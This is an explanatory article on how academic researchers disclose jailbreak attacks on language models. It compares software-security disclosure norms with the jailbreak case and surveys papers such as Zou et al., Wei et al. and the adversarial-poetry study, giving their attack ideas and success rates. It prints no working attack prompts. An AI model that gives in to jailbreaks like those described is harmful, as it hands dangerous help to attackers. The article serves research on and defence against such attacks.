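# How academic researchers disclose jailbreak attacks on language models

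## What a jailbreak paper reveals, and the disclosure rules it borrows from computer security

Jailbreak disclosure means reporting and publishing methods that make a language model answer requests its developer trained it to refuse. A researcher who finds such a method has to decide whom to tell, how long to wait before publishing, how much detail to include and whether to release the code. Most researchers take their habits from computer security, where people who find software flaws and companies that sell software argued over the same questions for years. Some of those habits carry over easily, but others rest on assumptions about software that are not true of a language model.

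### Basic terms

A language model learns by predicting text in a very large, varied collection of writing, and it acquires knowledge that could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. Its developer (the company that makes and serves it) then adds safety training, which uses ratings from people or other AI systems to teach the model to refuse certain kinds of request. Many developers also run filters that screen users' messages and the model's replies.

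A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to give an answer it learned to refuse. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) describes an attacker who has a request the model would refuse and submits an altered version, hoping for an on-topic answer to the original. When this works, the model does something well within its abilities that its developer wanted it not to do, so it has not malfunctioned in the ordinary sense.

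Researchers measure an attack by its attack success rate, the share of test requests on which it gets the forbidden answer. One attack that Wei and colleagues tried succeeded on 30 of 32 harmful requests to OpenAI's GPT-4 (94 percent) and on 26 of the same 32 to Anthropic's Claude v1.3 (81 percent). They counted any on-topic answer as a success without grading its accuracy, so these rates measure how often the models failed to refuse, not how much the answers would have helped a criminal.

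Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, single methods that work across many different harmful requests. In the system card for GPT-5.6 (the safety report released with the model in July 2026), OpenAI explains that serious help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. An attacker who needed a new jailbreak for every exchange would soon find the work impractical.

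How the attacker reaches the model also matters. Training a model sets its weights, the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its behavior. If the developer publishes the weights, the model is called "open-weight", and anyone can download it, run it on their own machines, inspect its internals and retrain it. Other models stay on the company's servers, and outsiders can use them only through a chat window or a programming interface. These users see only the text they send and the text they get back, while the company can log the traffic, close accounts and change the model overnight.

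An attack transfers when it is developed on one model and also works on another. Researchers can therefore develop an attack on an open-weight model, where they can see all the internals and nobody monitors them, and then try it on a commercial model, as Andy Zou and colleagues did in 2023.

Some details in a jailbreak paper are much more useful to an attacker than others. A paper may report only that the attack exists and how often it succeeds on each model. It may also explain why the attack works, print the exact prompts, or show samples of the forbidden answers. Many papers also come with attack artifacts, which are the code, prompts and datasets that let others rerun the attack.

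### How software security reached its compromise

Someone who found a software flaw could report it privately to the vendor, the company that made the software, and hope for a fix. But a vendor under no pressure could leave the flaw alone for years. The alternative was full disclosure, which meant publishing everything at once. This gave users a chance to protect themselves and embarrassed the vendor into acting, but criminals got the details on the same day the vendor did.

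Coordinated disclosure lies between these. The finder tells the vendor first and publishes later, either by agreement or after a set time. The period in between is called the embargo. Many AI papers use an older name, "responsible disclosure", for the same practice. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) call it a "hard-won compromise" after a long struggle between researchers and vendors. (Gleave heads FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests the safeguards of AI models.) The researcher agrees to delay publication, and the vendor can't keep the flaw secret forever.

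The compromise needed a go-between because one flaw often affects many companies' products. The CERT Coordination Center, part of the Software Engineering Institute in the United States, has filled this role since 1988. No single vendor can suppress a finding reported to the center, which coordinates fixes among the affected vendors and publishes an advisory once the fixes are out.

Disclosure in computer security also needed a deadline. The best-known is the 90-day deadline set by Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software. For flaws reported from January 2020, the team withheld details for the full 90 days by default, even when a fix came early. Security Magazine quoted the team as saying at the time that vendors were fixing 97.7 percent of its reported flaws within the deadline. In 2021 the team added 30 days for users to install the fix, which can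 take days or weeks in a complex corporate network (The Record, 2021).

Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, confirmed those terms, which give the vendor 90 days to fix a flaw and, if it meets that deadline, give users another 30 days to install the fix. He also announced a trial in which the team publicly names the vendor, the product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw. The team withholds all technical details until the deadline, so that the notice is "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* (2025) lists a Windows flaw that the team reported to Microsoft on July 17, 2025, with a deadline of October 15. Under these rules, the team would publish the details on October 31 if Microsoft fixed the flaw on October 1, or on October 15 if there was still no fix.

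### Where a jailbreak differs from a software bug

An embargo makes sense for software flaws because developers can usually fix them before it ends. A programmer rewrites the faulty lines, and the attack stops working for everyone who installs the new version. Jailbreaks can't be fixed this way because there are no faulty lines to rewrite. Wei and colleagues argue that jailbreaks are inherent to the way developers currently train models, partly because training a model to follow instructions can conflict with training it to refuse, and partly because safety training covers a narrower range of material than the general training before it. Their tests on Claude v1.3 support this argument. Anthropic had apparently trained that model against one popular family of attacks, all of which failed, but at least one attack of another kind succeeded for each of the 32 requests.

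A developer can still block a particular attack. In its own automated testing of GPT-5.6, OpenAI found a universal jailbreak that succeeded on 10 percent of a set of hacking tasks, and it added safeguards that cut the success rate to zero. People disagree about how much such fixes can achieve. Google has been reluctant to run disclosure programs for jailbreaks because, it says, fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. If they are right, reporting a jailbreak can help a developer block more than one prompt, though the fix would still be less complete than rewriting the faulty line of code in ordinary software.

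It can also be harder to identify every company affected by a jailbreak than by a software flaw. A software flaw can affect many vendors at once when they share a component, and the finder can often work out who uses it. Jailbreaks can transfer between language models that share no component but were trained on similar text in similar ways. Researchers have to test each model to learn whether an attack works on it, so they may miss some that are affected.

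The CVE system (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a public catalogue that gives each software flaw a number, so that everybody can tell which flaw a patch repairs. It can include flaws in AI products when the fault lies in ordinary code. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), the weekly bulletin of the disclosure-policy project disclose.io, the security company Wiz reported one such flaw in six AI coding assistants. Amazon and Cursor shipped fixes with CVE numbers, Google shipped a fix with its number pending, and Anthropic disputed that the behavior was a vulnerability. Even that untidy record lets an outsider see who fixed what. A jailbreak usually gets no number, so it is hard to tell whether two papers describe the same attack or whether a company ever dealt with it.

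Testing also carries risks for researchers. They can take apart a purchased program on their own, but they can test a company's hosted model only by sending it harmful requests through an account, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave note violates developers' usage policies. A safe harbor, meaning a promise not to ban or sue people who test in good faith, may not apply, because many companies exclude jailbreaks from the security programs that offer one. OpenAI may suspend or ban accounts whose requests cross its risk thresholds, and to a company, a researcher measuring a success rate on 100 questions about weapons looks much like someone who wants a weapon.

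The biggest difference concerns open-weight models. Their developer can release a better-defended version, but cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded. Old software also stays in use after a patch, which is why Project Zero added its 30 days. But software users usually have a motive to install a patch because the flaw endangers them, while someone who wants to misuse an open-weight model has a motive to keep the old copy. Open-weight models are also not far behind the leading closed models. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, found that the recent open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro perform about as well on cyber tasks as the leading closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 it had measured a gap of six to ten months.

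### One attack and four decisions

A hypothetical case shows how these differences affect an author. A university group develops an attack that succeeds on 90 of 100 harmful requests against an open-weight model. The attack transfers to models from three companies, A, B and C, with success rates of 70, 55 and 30 percent. The group's paper is nearly ready.

The group first has to decide whom to tell. Telling only Company A, whose model is the most vulnerable to the attack of the commercial ones, would leave B and C exposed on the day the paper appears, so the group has good reason to write to all three at once, as the CERT Coordination Center would. If it reports to A through a program with a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids the finder to talk about the finding, it may be unclear whether the group can still warn B and C. The group should also tell the developer of the open-weight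 model. The developer can't change copies that have already been downloaded, but it can train the next version differently, and firms that host the current version for customers can add filters.

How long to wait is harder to settle. Suppose the group borrows Project Zero's 90 days. Company A blocks the attack in a week, B takes two months, and C never answers. Publishing when A is ready would expose B, but waiting for C would let the slowest company block publication, which a fixed deadline is meant to prevent. The group also needs a way to test whether the attack is fixed, since A may have blocked only the wording in the report. Rerunning the 100 requests with fresh wording would show whether the 70 percent has fallen. A deadline does little to protect the open-weight model, because downloaded copies will be as vulnerable on day 90 as on day one.

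The group can decide what to print based on how the material would be used. The success rates and the list of affected models show the public how serious the problem is and do little to help an attacker. Printing the models' full answers to requests about weapons would add danger and almost no scientific value. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a FAR.AI technical report, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) printed abridged answers with the jailbreaks removed and sent the complete transcripts privately to the affected companies.

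Deciding how to describe the attack itself is difficult. In 2023 Wei and colleagues left out the exact prompts for their strongest attacks but explained the ideas behind them. This keeps a ready-made tool from people who could not build one. But Timm and colleagues expect prompts copied word for word from public sources to work less well, because companies patch the ones that circulate widely. They expect the underlying mechanism to keep working in a new form. So an author who explains the mechanism but withholds the prompt may be withholding the part that would have lost its effectiveness soonest.

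The group's last decision is who gets the code and the test requests. Other researchers can use the code to check the 90 percent figure and test new defenses against the same attack. An attacker can also use it on the open-weight model for as long as copies exist, and perhaps to produce new variants that transfer to A, B and C after they have blocked the first one. The group could post the code publicly, give it to researchers who ask and can prove their identity, or send it only to the companies. It can also release the test requests without the attack, so that others can measure their own models on the same scale. The group can release more later if it starts cautiously, but it can't take back code that strangers have copied.

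### How robust leading models are in the second half of 2026

In the week of July 13, 2026, FAR.AI tested four leading models on requests about cyberattacks and about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Timm and colleagues counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than 75 percent of the requests in at least one of those domains. Of 1,000 attacks that they assembled at random from mostly public techniques, 63 were universal against Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), and 18 against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of 500 that experts assembled, 385 were universal against Grok and 231 against Gemini. They estimated that finding a universal jailbreak by random search cost about $58 on average for Grok and $278 for Gemini. They found none against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the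 AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), estimates that finding one by the same method would cost more than $14,000, if one exists. The test left out attacks that adapt to their target by trial and error, so its results are a lower bound on how vulnerable the models are. According to OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks in every round of its testing of GPT-5.6, often within hours. Its testers could read the safety monitor's reasoning and see live whether a filter had flagged them, which real attackers cannot do. OpenAI worked to block the specific jailbreaks before launch, but the institute expects further testing to turn up similar ones. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported in September that the newer GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5 percent of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, against 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, which leaves about one request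 in twelve for the surrounding filters to catch.

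## Warn the companies, then publish in full: Zou et al. and Nicholas Carlini's case for attack research

In July 2023, six researchers who had developed a jailbreak attack had to decide whom to warn, how long to wait, what to print and whether to release the code. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang et al., 2023) describes a program that uses open-weight models to search for text that, when added to a harmful request, makes a model answer it. Until then, people had written most jailbreaks by hand. The new attack worked across many kinds of request, and it also worked on commercial chatbots whose internals the researchers could not see. Two of the six, Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr, worked at Google DeepMind, so they were attacking their employer's model as well as its competitors'.

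### What the group released

Zou et al. shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing. They give no date for this warning and mention no embargo, so the companies may have had days or months of notice. They do not mention warning the makers of the other open-weight models they tested, such as Falcon and ChatGLM.

Zou et al. released their code and their test data of 500 harmful requests and 500 harmful passages for a model to reproduce. They withheld the full attack texts and cut the detailed dangerous instructions from one set of sample answers, although an appendix gave complete transcripts of others. Withholding the attack texts offered little protection, because anyone who ran the code could produce new ones.

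The table shows the share of 388 harmful requests that each commercial model answered.

| Model | Asked directly | With the attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 1.8% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 8.0% | 46.9% |
| PaLM-2 (Google) | 0.0% | 66.0% |
| Claude 1 (Anthropic) | 0.0% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 (Anthropic) | 0.0% | 2.1% |

The last column counts a request as answered if any one of four attack texts worked. In their introduction, Zou et al. report success rates of up to 84 percent for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66 percent for PaLM-2 and 2.1 percent for Claude. The first figure doesn't show the gap between OpenAI's two models, and the last applies only to Claude 2. Zou et al. also doubted that the newer models were as robust as they looked. They had developed the attack on Vicuna, an open-weight model trained on ChatGPT's answers, which may have made the attack unusually effective on GPT-3.5.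 They suspected that a filter in front of Claude accounted for some of its resistance.

### The reasons for publishing in full

Zou and colleagues write in their ethics section that it is important "to disclose this research in full" despite the risks. They argue that the method is simple, that similar methods had already appeared in print, and that any dedicated team would have found it eventually. They add that handmade jailbreaks were already circulating widely, so releasing their attack would do little extra harm "for the time being".

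Zou et al.'s own results make the claim about discovery less certain. They ask why nobody had built such an attack before, given how closely it followed earlier work. Their method got Vicuna to reproduce an exact harmful passage in 88 percent of tests, compared with 25 percent for the best earlier method, and they trace the improvement to what looks like a minor design change. Earlier in 2023, a capable team that included Carlini and Nasr had tried automatic search and reported that it could not reliably produce attacks of this kind. Somebody else would probably have found the method before long, but publication saved attackers an unknown amount of time. Because the method is simple, attackers who could never have invented it may still be able to run it.

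The argument about harm has a similar weakness. It assumes that handmade jailbreaks are as useful to a criminal as automatic ones, but Zou et al. suspected that automated attacks, being faster and more effective, might make many existing safeguards insufficient. If so, we can't learn much about what the new attack added by counting the handmade jailbreaks in circulation. Their stronger point was about what the models of 2023 could do. They expected the risk to grow as people used language models more widely and let them act on their own.

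By 2026, the argument that publishing an attack does little harm depends on which model was attacked. It still has some force for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Timm and colleagues jailbroke both so cheaply that one more published attack gives a determined person little they could not already get. But publishing a working universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, with code, would give attackers something they could not easily put together from public sources.

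Today's models can also do more damage than those of 2023. In a November 2025 essay, Carlini described how criminals could use a language model to read every file on a victim's computer and write a blackmail letter based on them (quoted in Willison 2026). In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos model to a small group of security researchers instead of releasing it. In June the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Willison, a software developer who writes a widely read blog on AI, notes that a jailbreak had triggered the government's response and that Anthropic called the jailbreak "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". The government's reaction doesn't show how much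 harm that jailbreak could have done, but researchers today can't assume, as Zou and colleagues reasonably could, that one more jailbreak will make little difference.

Zou and colleagues expected the examples in their paper to stop working because they had warned the companies, but they did not know whether anyone could adequately fix the underlying problem. Five months later their co-author Zico Kolter began a talk, which FAR.AI published as *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), by announcing a live demonstration on ChatGPT. He called this "a very unwise decision" and joked that someone in the audience might be rushing out an update, so he evidently thought the attack might still work. In June 2026 Willison still wondered whether Anthropic had ever dealt with this class of attack, though he thought its newer filters were relevant.

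### Carlini's wider case

Carlini has made the fullest case for publishing attacks, and he has worked for AI developers throughout the period. He spent seven years at Google, first at Google Brain and then at Google DeepMind. He moved to Anthropic in March 2025 and was still there in June 2026.

In the 2025 Machine Learning Street Talk podcast interview *Nicholas Carlini (Google DeepMind)*, Carlini says he wrote his June 2024 essay *Why I Attack* because people were angry with him for breaking their defenses. They accused him of not caring about humanity and of wanting to make them look bad. He admits that he attacks systems because he enjoys it, not because he set out to do the most good, but he argues that people do better work on problems they like. He thinks that he would be a poor doctor but is good at attacks, and that attacks generally move the field forward.

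Carlini makes a separate argument for publishing attacks in Latent Space's *Why you should write your own LLM benchmarks*, a 2024 interview. He argues that nobody can tell whether a system is secure without knowing the best attack on it, so the best known attack should be public so that people can at least defend against that one. If researchers leave attacks unexplored, somebody else may find one, keep it secret for a couple of months and then try it on every system within reach.

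Carlini's best example is a model-stealing attack rather than a jailbreak. He and his colleagues found a way to copy one layer of a commercial language model by sending it carefully chosen queries. OpenAI gave them written permission to run the attack on its models, on the condition that they delete what they took. They then notified every company they knew to be vulnerable, gave them all 90 days to fix the problem, and published once they had. OpenAI removed some API features, which annoyed some customers. Carlini likes this case because a company took an attack seriously enough to make its product less useful.

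Carlini also says that was unusual. He told Latent Space that GPT-4 would have been almost exactly the same if the whole field of attacks on machine learning had never existed. In a September 2024 remark that Willison quotes, he said researchers had written over 9,000 papers in ten years on how to make image classifiers resist such attacks, with very little progress. These remarks weaken the case for publishing attacks on the ground that they lead to better models.

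Publishing an attack can be useful even when nobody knows how to repair the model. Carlini told Machine Learning Street Talk that he expected models to stay vulnerable to fairly simple attacks for a long time, and that engineers would have to design the surrounding systems so that a wrong answer could not cause a terrible action. To do that, they need to know how unreliable the model is. Lawmakers need the same information, and Carlini is content to let them decide what to do with it. This is a better argument for publishing than the hope of a patch, but it mainly supports reporting that an attack works and how often. An engineer doesn't need the attack code to decide against giving a model access to a bank account.

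Carlini is much less sure about embargoes. He accepts the reasoning behind Project Zero's 90 days, and notes that researchers gave Intel and other companies much longer to deal with Spectre and Meltdown, two serious processor flaws, because they were hard to fix and criminals seemed unlikely to find them soon. But he sees no such purpose in an embargo on an attack that researchers have failed to stop for ten years. "Another 90 days is not going to help you at all", he said. He might tell the company as a courtesy, so that it can add a filter against the particular attack before the paper appears. Zou and colleagues' 2023 warning looks much like that kind of courtesy.

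If waiting brings no fix, that could be a reason either to publish the whole paper at once or to withhold the dangerous part permanently. Carlini says biologists would withhold a recipe for a new pathogen, since a disclosure period would not help there either. He leans toward the customs of software security because he trained in that field, but says he doesn't know which comparison is right. In January 2025 he expected the field to settle on norms within a year or two, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave were still calling jailbreak disclosure broken in 2026.

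He also hopes models will become strong enough that "a random person off the street" can't easily use ready-made code from GitHub, the code-sharing site, to make them misbehave. Until then, researchers who post working attacks there, as he and his co-authors did in 2023, help supply that code.

### Publishing from inside a company

Carlini states the same position more briefly in *Career Update* (2025), which explains his move to Anthropic. He believes that research on security flaws in machine learning should be open by default, because the field has much to learn and little time, and that scientific papers should be written for scientists, without promotional puffery or legal hedging. He writes that Google DeepMind's leadership did not share these beliefs and that getting approval for papers had become considerably harder. He had managed to publish only by pushing papers through regardless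 of the rules.

This is one person's account of a dispute with his employer, and he keeps the details private. But it does show that a company can restrict attack research without asking an outside researcher for an embargo. Readers have no way to know how many papers were held back.

Carlini expected Anthropic to be better. As far as he could tell, its staff treated safety as research to publish and not as a commercial advantage. He had spent more than twenty hours talking to people there, but he was only just joining, so his praise is weak evidence of how the company would behave. He says nobody should trust a company completely. He acknowledges that he got special treatment and doesn't know whether others could get the same assurances.

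Warning a company is unusually easy for Carlini, so his experience is hard to copy. For the model-copying attack, he could email people he knew at OpenAI, and lawyers on both sides worked out the terms. A doctoral student with a new jailbreak may have no contact at the company and no legal department. At Anthropic, Carlini can also try to influence a model's design before its release, which outsiders can't do. On the other hand, he has a professional interest in work that helps developers and can hardly judge his own employer as an outsider would, though none of this makes his arguments wrong.

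### Breaking published defenses

Much of Carlini's work attacks other researchers' defenses, and in these cases he usually warns another academic. In 2024, IEEE S&P, a leading computer security conference, accepted a paper on a defense against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model make a mistake. Carlini (2024) points out in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* that the paper's results were mathematically impossible.

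The researchers who built the defense had tested it on pictures of handwritten digits. Each pixel has a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and in one test the attacker could change every pixel by up to 0.5. That is enough to turn every picture into the same gray square. A classifier can then only guess among ten digits, so it can be right about 10 percent of the time at best. They reported more than 60 percent. In another test, their classifier was right more often under attack (94 percent) than without one (83 percent).

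Carlini found a bug in their test code, and when he changed one line, the model's accuracy fell to zero. He told the authors, who added a component missing from their paper. He broke that with another one-line change and told them again. They said there was another fix but did not show it to him. He emailed them six times over six weeks and asked the conference's chairs for help. Two weeks before the conference, he published his account and the changed lines of code. When the authors sent new code later that month, he broke that too. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), his short paper on the same defense, reports a 100 percent attack success rate after the first correction.

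Carlini handled this much as Project Zero handles a vendor that misses its deadline, but the risks were small. The defense protected classifiers of test images, so his code was almost useless to criminals, and other researchers learned not to rely on a false result. Someone who publishes a jailbreak for a widely used chatbot faces a much harder trade-off.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues worked on a larger scale in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), testing 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and related attacks. They broke most of them with success rates above 90 percent, though most of the original papers had reported rates close to zero. The original tests had largely used fixed collections of old attacks or weak automatic ones, while Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defense. This is strong evidence that published defenses need hostile testing by outsiders, since a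 company that trusted the original figures would have been badly misled.

It is weaker evidence for releasing every attack in full. Defenders do need enough detail to repeat the test, as the dispute over Glaze showed. Glaze is a University of Chicago tool that alters artists' images to stop AI systems from imitating their style. When Hönig, Rando, Carlini and Tramèr published an attack on it, the Glaze team first tested its own reconstruction of the method. The attackers then shared their code, and the team found that it produced better images than the reconstruction. The team needed the real code to judge the attack properly, but researchers can send code to defenders without publishing it.

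### Rando's case for fewer jailbreak papers

Javier Rando, who worked on the Glaze attack with Carlini, argues that researchers should by default avoid working on new jailbreaks. In his 2025 ICLR Blogposts essay *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, he compares the field to research groups' competition for higher scores on ImageNet, a collection of labeled pictures. He says that a typical jailbreak paper slightly changes a method already known to work on some models so that it succeeds 5 percent more often, and that readers learn nothing new about why the models fail. As evidence, he notes that researchers testing a model's robustness still use Zou and colleagues' original attack rather than its slightly improved successors.

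Rando thinks a jailbreak paper belongs at a main conference if it reveals a weakness in a model or defense that somebody claims is robust. The attacked model should have been trained to resist jailbreaks, and the requests should violate its developer's rules. Otherwise the attack may only show that the model has no defenses. He also welcomes work on new kinds of system, such as models that take images as well as text, or agents that act on a user's behalf. He sees little value in another fictional scenario or another way to encode a request, since everyone knows that both can work. He also sees little value in a small change that gets an old attack past a patch, because researchers already know that such patches don't fix the underlying weakness.

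Carlini commented on a draft of the essay, and his own work largely passes these tests. Zou and colleagues had found a new kind of attack on models with safety training, and the 2024 and 2025 papers broke defenses that their creators had called robust. Rando objects to wasted effort, not danger, and does not ask researchers to keep important findings secret. His advice could still reduce misuse a little, because fewer variants would circulate.

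Carlini records three replies from colleagues. One is that authors are poor judges of their own work, since nearly everyone believes that their paper is the one worth writing, so reviewers should help judge it. He agrees, but hopes that his essay will make authors think before they start. Reviewers also see a paper late, and by the time they reject it, its authors may already have posted it online with the code.

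Others defended small improvements because they bring people into the field and build up knowledge that may lead to a breakthrough. Rando largely accepts this but replies that newcomers could learn as much from a more promising problem. Repeating a known attack may be good training for a student, but training is a weaker reason to publish the result than to do the work, and a still weaker reason to release a tool that works on a commercial model.

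The last reply was that systems are becoming more robust, so the steady stream of attacks may be doing some good. Rando agrees that systems are harder to break in practice, but he credits most of the change to closed commercial systems with many components that outsiders can't inspect. Those components protect users but make it harder for researchers to tell whether anyone has solved the underlying problem. When Timm and colleagues tested Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, they could measure how well each system resisted attacks but could not see which part of it stopped them.

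Rando's tests help a group decide whether to start a project, but they give little help in deciding how to disclose a successful attack. An attack that improves a known method by 5 percent is dull and usually adds little danger. A new weakness in a system people thought was secure makes a much better paper, but it is also the most useful to an attacker. If researchers follow his advice, they will publish fewer jailbreaks, but releasing the code could help attackers in a larger share of cases.

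## Warn the companies and hold the strongest material back: Wei et al. and the dispute over attack code

In July 2023, the same month Zou and colleagues released their attack code, Wei and colleagues disclosed their attacks more cautiously. Before submitting their paper, they sent preliminary results to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models they had attacked. Both companies acknowledged the work, and Wei and colleagues coordinated with them again before the public release. The examples printed in the paper use a mild request about which tools would cut down a stop sign. Wei and colleagues left out the exact prompts for their strongest attacks to make misuse harder "while the issues we highlight are resolved".

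Wei et al. could hold back their strongest prompts because they were explaining why safety training fails, not promoting a tool. They proposed two causes, which they called competing objectives (the conflict between following instructions and refusing) and mismatched generalization (the narrow range of safety training). To test these ideas, they compared simple attacks with near-copies that lacked the feature they thought made the attacks work. One attack succeeded on 22 percent of requests to GPT-4, and its near-copy succeeded on 6 percent. For another pair, the rates were 25 percent and zero. Readers can follow and repeat these comparisons without seeing the strongest prompts.

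The success rates of the strongest attacks are harder to check, since readers can't rerun prompts they don't have. Wei and colleagues did show that they hadn't just fitted the attacks to their 32 test requests. They tried the best three on 317 other requests they had not looked at beforehand, and the top attack still succeeded on 93 percent with GPT-4 and 87 percent with Claude v1.3. This is a good internal check, but it doesn't replace independent replication.

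Leaving out the prompts also gave limited protection, because a skilled reader could have rebuilt the strongest attacks. These combined simpler attacks, and the paper describes the simpler ones and lists which went into each combination. Wei and colleagues were withholding the prompts until certain issues were resolved, but they argue in the same paper that larger models and more training of the same kind will not remove the weakness. The issues may therefore never be resolved, in which case they would be withholding the prompts permanently.

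### How later authors have divided the material

Other researchers now also publish some material and withhold the rest, but they disagree about which part is dangerous. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) reported in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* that many models answer harmful requests rewritten as verse. They withheld their 20 handwritten poems and printed a harmless one about a baker instead. Their paper has no section on ethics or disclosure, but Farrant (2025) reported in the Euronews article *Poetry can trick AI chatbots into ignoring safety rules, new research shows* that the team had contacted every company involved before publication and offered them the full dataset. Only Anthropic had replied, to confirm that it was reviewing the study.

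In *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of attacks that unfold over a conversation, the independent researcher Owiredu-Ashley withheld the successful prompts but offered them to researchers on request. Owiredu-Ashley did not notify any companies, reasoning that the methods were already widely known and the study had found no new technical vulnerability.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), by contrast, sent technical reports to four developers on January 21, 2026, more than four months before their paper, *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies*, appeared in June, and then shared their code and prompt templates.

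| Paper | Companies told | Withheld | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, July 2023 | OpenAI, Anthropic | Prompts for the strongest attacks | Mild examples and a description of the methods |
| Bisconti and colleagues, November 2025 | All nine companies, according to Farrant | The poems | A harmless stand-in poem and the success rates |
| Owiredu-Ashley, March 2026 | None | Successful prompts and two of the five harmful tasks | Code, conversation logs and scores |
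| Wang and colleagues, June 2026 | OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, Anthropic | Harmful requests inside the templates; raw outputs, which they encrypted | Code and prompt templates |

Owiredu-Ashley's reason for telling nobody is only partly convincing. A company may know a family of attacks well and still not know which wordings work on its newest model. The prompts also may not have been the most dangerous part, because the released materials Owiredu-Ashley lists include a language model retrained to write attacks without refusing. Anyone with that model can generate new prompts, just as anyone with Zou and colleagues' code could generate new attack texts.

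Wang and colleagues replaced the harmful requests in their templates with placeholders and describe the result as "desensitized". The placeholders do little more than keep unpleasant text out of the templates. An attacker already has a request in mind and needs only the template, which is the jailbreak, to get a model to answer it. The researchers' repository also includes a collection of harmful test requests. They had a better reason to encrypt the outputs, which may contain the harmful information itself.

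### What critics of the poetry paper could not check

The poetry paper drew the sharpest criticism for withholding data. In *Prompt Injection Through Poetry* (Schneier on Security, 2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier rejected the team's safety argument and wrote, "They should release their data."

Queiroz (2025), in *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs*, gives more detailed reasons. Besides testing the 20 handwritten poems, Bisconti and colleagues had a language model turn 1,200 requests from a public benchmark into verse, and other language models judged most of the answers. Without the poems, outsiders can't check whether the verse kept the meaning of the original requests, or whether meter, metaphor or mere strangeness made the attack work. Queiroz still calls the effect robust, but objects that it lacks independent replication. Queiroz also cites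 a harsher post on the blog *Pivot to AI*, which dismissed the paper as marketing.

Bisconti and colleagues had anticipated some of this. They used open-weight models as judges so that others could rerun the scoring, and they collected 2,100 human ratings of 600 answers, which they say agreed strongly with the models' judgments. But their paper contains inconsistencies that an outsider would want to resolve. Verse raised success rates by up to 18 times according to the abstract, but by up to three times according to the introduction. For the handwritten poems, the text gives success rates of 45 to 55 percent against Anthropic's Claude models, but the table lists 10, 35 and 45 percent.

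According to Farrant, the team noted that the poems would be easy to replicate. That is a weak reason to withhold them, because anyone who wants to misuse the method can write a new poem, and the paper's title already reveals the idea. Only people who want to check the published figures need the original 20. Eight of the poems concern chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so there may be good grounds for keeping those private, but the other 12 need not be withheld for the same reason.

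The lab's follow-up, *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026), offers researchers controlled access to additional materials, case by case and "solely at our discretion". This is better than no access, but a critic can check the work only if its authors agree. The arrangement would be more convincing if an independent body held the material.

### The case for releasing attack code, and the case against

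People who favor releasing attack code want others to be able to repeat the results, test defenses and compare models on the same attacks. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for all of these benefits. The researchers ran 30 published attacks against ten models, using the same test requests and automatic judge. The attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.1 about 30 percent of the time on average, but the success rates of individual attacks ranged from zero to 94 percent. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, looked much safer, with an average of 9 percent, but one attack succeeded 82 percent of the time. A tester with only a handful of attacks could easily have missed that weakness.

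Fang and colleagues' work also shows why a published success rate can be hard to repeat. They matched each paper's settings as closely as they could, but their results still differed from the published ones by 5.7 percentage points on average, some higher and some lower. One attack scored 20 points higher than its inventors had reported, partly because the new version made more retries. Papers often leave out such details, but the code usually shows them.

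The main objection to publishing working attack code is that it lets people run attacks they could not have built. Fang and colleagues concede that their system "may lower the barrier for misuse", although they published its code. Defenders benefit from the same code, but researchers can send it to them privately. The benefits of replication and testing are therefore a stronger reason to give researchers access than to post code for anyone to download. With private access, though, somebody has to decide who counts as a researcher, and a student without connections may not get access.

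MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, does not publish the attack strings from its jailbreak benchmark. In a draft version, it tested 39 text models and found that attacks lowered their safety scores by about 20 percentage points on average. It withholds the strings partly to avoid helping criminals and partly to protect the benchmark. A developer who had them could train a model to refuse those particular texts and get a better score without making the model much safer.

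But the public has to trust the results, because MLCommons did not name the models in this draft and outsiders can't rerun the attacks to see how much grading errors affected the scores. MLCommons reports that its automatic judge has a false-unsafe rate of 29.7 percent, so the judge often marks acceptable answers as violations. MLCommons considers the error rates too high for important decisions.

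### What conferences require and what authors do

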